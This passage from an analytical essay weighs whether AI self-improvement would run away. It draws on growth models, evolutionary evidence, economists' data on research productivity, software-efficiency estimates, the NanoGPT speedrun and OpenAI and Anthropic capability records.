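If design is disproportionately hard, there is no runaway, and growth is slower than exponential. But progress never stops, whatever the value of *k*. Naam's squared difficulty led to a ceiling of 4 when every machine started afresh, but now it gives a steady climb past 4. Felten's *T* log *T* is close to Naam's case, since it corresponds to a *k* slightly below 2.

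The result assumes that research speeds up in proportion to capability. If speed grows as *C* to the power *p*, the runaway happens whenever *k* is below *p*. For example, if a machine with twice the capability did research four times as fast, *p* would be 2, and the runaway would happen even if difficulty grew as the 1.9 power of capability. Chalmers's remark about Turing suggests that *p* could be above 1. Economists have a reason to put it lower. Twice as many researchers working at once get less than twice as much done because they duplicate each other's efforts, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the stepping-on-toes effect. The outcome depends as much on how quickly the designers improve as on how hard design gets, though people who argue about step 3 usually discuss only the difficulty.

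*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that equations like these treat improvement as continuous, while real systems improve in generations. Suppose each machine is twice as capable as its designer and takes half as long to build. If the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into two years. But if training and testing always take at least a month, capability can double at most twelve times in a year, a large but finite gain of 4,096-fold. The essay also identifies a narrow class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, for example when the growth rate is proportional to *C* log *C*.

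### The evolutionary timetable

Evolution has produced capable minds at least once, and fossils and genes give rough dates for the steps. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old. Animals with neurons are perhaps 600 million years old, the human and chimpanzee lines separated 6 or 7 million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Rodney Brooks argued from a similar timeline in 1991 that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move about and sense the world. Zador later made the same argument.

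The gaps between steps shortened, whereas they should have lengthened if every step had been disproportionately harder than the last and evolution had searched at a constant rate. The rate of search wasn't constant, but correcting for that makes the late steps look even easier, since microbes are far more numerous than apes and some divide every hour.

However, the steps do not correspond to equal gains on any test, and people choose them by tracing their own history backward. The physicist Brandon Carter raised a subtler problem in 1983. Observers exist only where every step needed to produce them has already happened, so they will find all those steps in their past, however unlikely the steps were.

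This distorts the timing as well. The economist Robin Hanson has illustrated the effect with locks. Suppose someone has one hour to pick two locks in turn by trial and error. The first lock takes 10 hours on average and the second takes 100, so the attempt succeeds about once in 2,000 tries. In the successful tries, each lock takes about 20 minutes on average, even though the second is ten times as hard. The long gaps in the history of life may likewise be almost useless for judging which step was harder.

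The last gap, between an ape's mind and a human one, is more informative. It lasted a few million years, whereas a very hard step should on average take up a sizeable share of the billions of years available. This step was therefore probably not among the very hard ones, given everything that came before it.

Evidence from animals that are not our ancestors largely avoids Carter's problem, because people could have existed without those animals. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made this point in a 2012 paper on evolutionary arguments about AI. Birds are the best case. They split from the mammal line about 320 million years ago, and biologists have long disputed whether the two groups inherited their elaborate forebrain circuits or evolved them separately. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared developing brains in chickens, geckos and mice. They found that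 circuits with similar functions in adult birds and mammals arise from neurons born in different places and at different times. The same year, Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues reported that birds and mammals share most kinds of inhibitory neuron in this part of the forebrain, but that many of the excitatory neurons have diverged.

Circuits good enough for a crow or an ape seem to have evolved at least twice, which would be unlikely if only a freak accident could produce them. Both lineages started with the same basic neurons and a simple forebrain, though, and those may have been the hard part. No bird has invented writing, so this convergence gives no evidence about the last step.

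### How fast the human brain grew

Brain volume in the human line roughly tripled in three million years, from about 450 cubic centimetres to about 1,350. At 25 years per generation, that is an average gain of less than 0.001% in each of some 120,000 generations, although biologists usually call the increase fast. The guppy breeders produced a 9% difference between their lines in two generations. The comparison is limited, because breeders would run out of existing genetic variants long before they tripled a brain. Still, it suggests that a shortage of workable designs did not slow the increase for most of that time. Food, childbirth and the slow growth of children are more likely causes, and none of them shows how hard a larger brain is to design.

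Eliezer Yudkowsky read the same record in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as evidence against steeply diminishing returns. Mutation and selection did not become better at designing brains as human ancestors grew more intelligent, yet selection kept favouring larger brains despite their drawbacks. Yudkowsky infers that the benefits of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh those drawbacks all the way from ape to human, and that a roughly constant design effort produced gains that did not shrink sharply.

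I think this is a fair inference about fitness and a shakier one about capability.

A bigger brain can be an advantage simply because rivals have bigger brains too, as height is for trees in a forest, without making anyone much better at solving problems. Much of what people can do also comes from knowledge that earlier generations passed down, which is learned content and not architecture. Paul Christiano objected in 2018 that evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for anything like technology, so a sudden improvement once selection began to favor it is a poor guide to what to expect from engineers who have aimed at useful abilities all along.

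### Whether ideas get harder to find

Human research has better records, since people count researchers and money. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses these records to argue that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. A single bottleneck can hold back a process even when everything else improves. And exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in the tasks people use computers for.

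In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. People often cite this as an example of new ideas becoming much harder to find.

By the definition in step 3, the difficulty of increasing chip density grew much less than proportionally. Density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times. If difficulty had grown in proportion to density, the labour per doubling would have doubled each time, growing about two-million-fold overall. It grew 18-fold, or about 15% per doubling, which makes *k* about 0.2.

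Bloom and colleagues' method gives an exponent far below 1 for chips but far above 1 for the United States economy as a whole. They found that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while growth slowed, so the same percentage gain in productivity took about 41 times as much research. Productivity rose only three- or fourfold in that time, which puts the exponent, *k*, at about 3. Neither transistors per chip nor national productivity measures intelligence, and it isn't obvious whether designing a mind would be more like improving chips or raising national productivity.

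Chess at least tests something like thinking, but its rating scale is also a problem. A player rated 100 Elo points above another should score about 64% against them, and every further 120 points doubles the odds. If each doubling of the inputs adds 60 points, the inputs have to grow exponentially for steady gains in points, as Princeton CITP's graph of ratings suggests, but only as the square of the odds of winning. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, and it is for comparing players, but that doesn't make it the natural measure of a machine's ability to design other machines.

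Small gains on such a scale can also decide who wins. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016 had about 3358. *Complexity no Bar to AI* calculates that the program should win about 94% of games against Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches, because small advantages add up over the moves of a game and the games of a match. Gwern grants that returns diminish, and thinks they did for evolution too. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse and doesn't seem eleven times as clever. Despite these diminishing returns, humans, who have many more neurons than cats, have transformed the planet.

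The essay also illustrates the point with a fable about two roundworms. One asks whether larger minds are possible, and the other replies that solving a maze is exponentially hard, so a worm with a thousand neurons could hardly do better than one with 302. It adds that the larger worm's genes could no longer place each cell individually. Both premises might be true, but the conclusion is still badly wrong.

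### Returns to software research

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have tried to estimate the exponent for AI software. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. Tom Davidson, quoted in *The AI explosion might never happen*, says that above a certain level of returns, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last until returns worsen, while below that level each doubling takes longer.

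The estimates use a number *r*, which is how many times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Total work grows as capability to the power *k*, so doubling the work multiplies capability by 2 to the power 1/*k*. With efficiency as the measure of capability, *r* is therefore 1/*k*, and the threshold of *r* = 1 is the same as *k* = 1. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that *r* would start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. That puts *k* between about 0.3 and 2.5, with 0.83 in the middle. The range includes both a runaway and a marked slowdown, so the estimate can't settle step 3, though it counts slightly against that step.

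Efficiency is also convenient to measure, but it may make progress look greater than it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because the same chips can run a growing number of equally able researchers. The essay describes the model as something like a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

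The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a rare record of hours worked. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, an estimate METR calls very uncertain. A 33-fold gain is about 350 such steps, so the whole series would have taken some 5,600 hours, less than three years of full-time work for one person. Most of the hours the contributors described went into ideas that failed.

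If difficulty had grown in proportion to speed, the last 1% gain in speed would have taken 33 times as much effort as the first. METR's data on individual records could rule this out, though an average can't. The task also allows quick progress because a failed idea wastes only minutes of computing.

METR (2026) used the contest to find the largest budget at which an AI does such research more cheaply than people. It prefers problems that people have already optimised heavily, because gains on them are better evidence of real usefulness. Six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from a record set in March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models found none. Stronger models have appeared since.

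### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It lists how well the company's base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code, an unusually long record from a single laboratory. The measure is loss, which it calls log-perplexity. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to a choice among 2.1.

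In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to 13 of these models for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old pace, and takes about one at the new pace. This acceleration is contrary to the expectation that each further gain will come more slowly than the last.

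The faster pace doesn't show that the problem has become easier, though, because progress depends on how much work goes in as well as on how hard each gain is. If OpenAI put in seven times as much work, the difficulty may not have changed at all. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The company has not published the hours, the computing or the share of AI labour behind each model, and nobody can work out *k* without those figures.

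The timing may also be misleading. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the jump reflects two years of ordinary human research arriving at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 the same way. On this account, the company had struggled to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem, and then had plenty of unused computing power. Progress would therefore look slower than it was until the results appeared, and faster than it was when they did.

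Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out because OpenAI's test sample is small.

No one knows how low the loss can go, either. Some of what programmers type is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3. OpenAI expects progress to look slower near the minimum, even as each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence.

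Loss also doesn't capture anything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while publishing Anthropic's own curve. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures released by Kaplan that show OpenAI's losses alongside a capability index combining many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
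|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores of OpenAI's models from 127 to 149 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o3. Someone tracking only loss would see almost no progress in the years before 2026, even though the models improved substantially.

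The field has often overlooked simple insights for years, and Pachocki thinks AI could rapidly produce many of them in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. That would weaken step 3 further, because it would mean that much of the past difficulty lay in finding short ideas, and that a better searcher could find many of them quickly.

### When machines do some of the work

METR also studied Anthropic from the inside and found, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI labour probably accounts for most of the increase, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to step 3, from the public version.

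Another possible explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, when they began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared and AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025. If this explanation is right, the acceleration came from one productive idea and would be weak evidence about whether AI labour can keep outpacing the difficulty.

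In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that it can only handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. The length of tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts had predicted. If Naam is right, the same work has raised capability less than the benchmarks suggest, and any *k* calculated from benchmark scores is too low.
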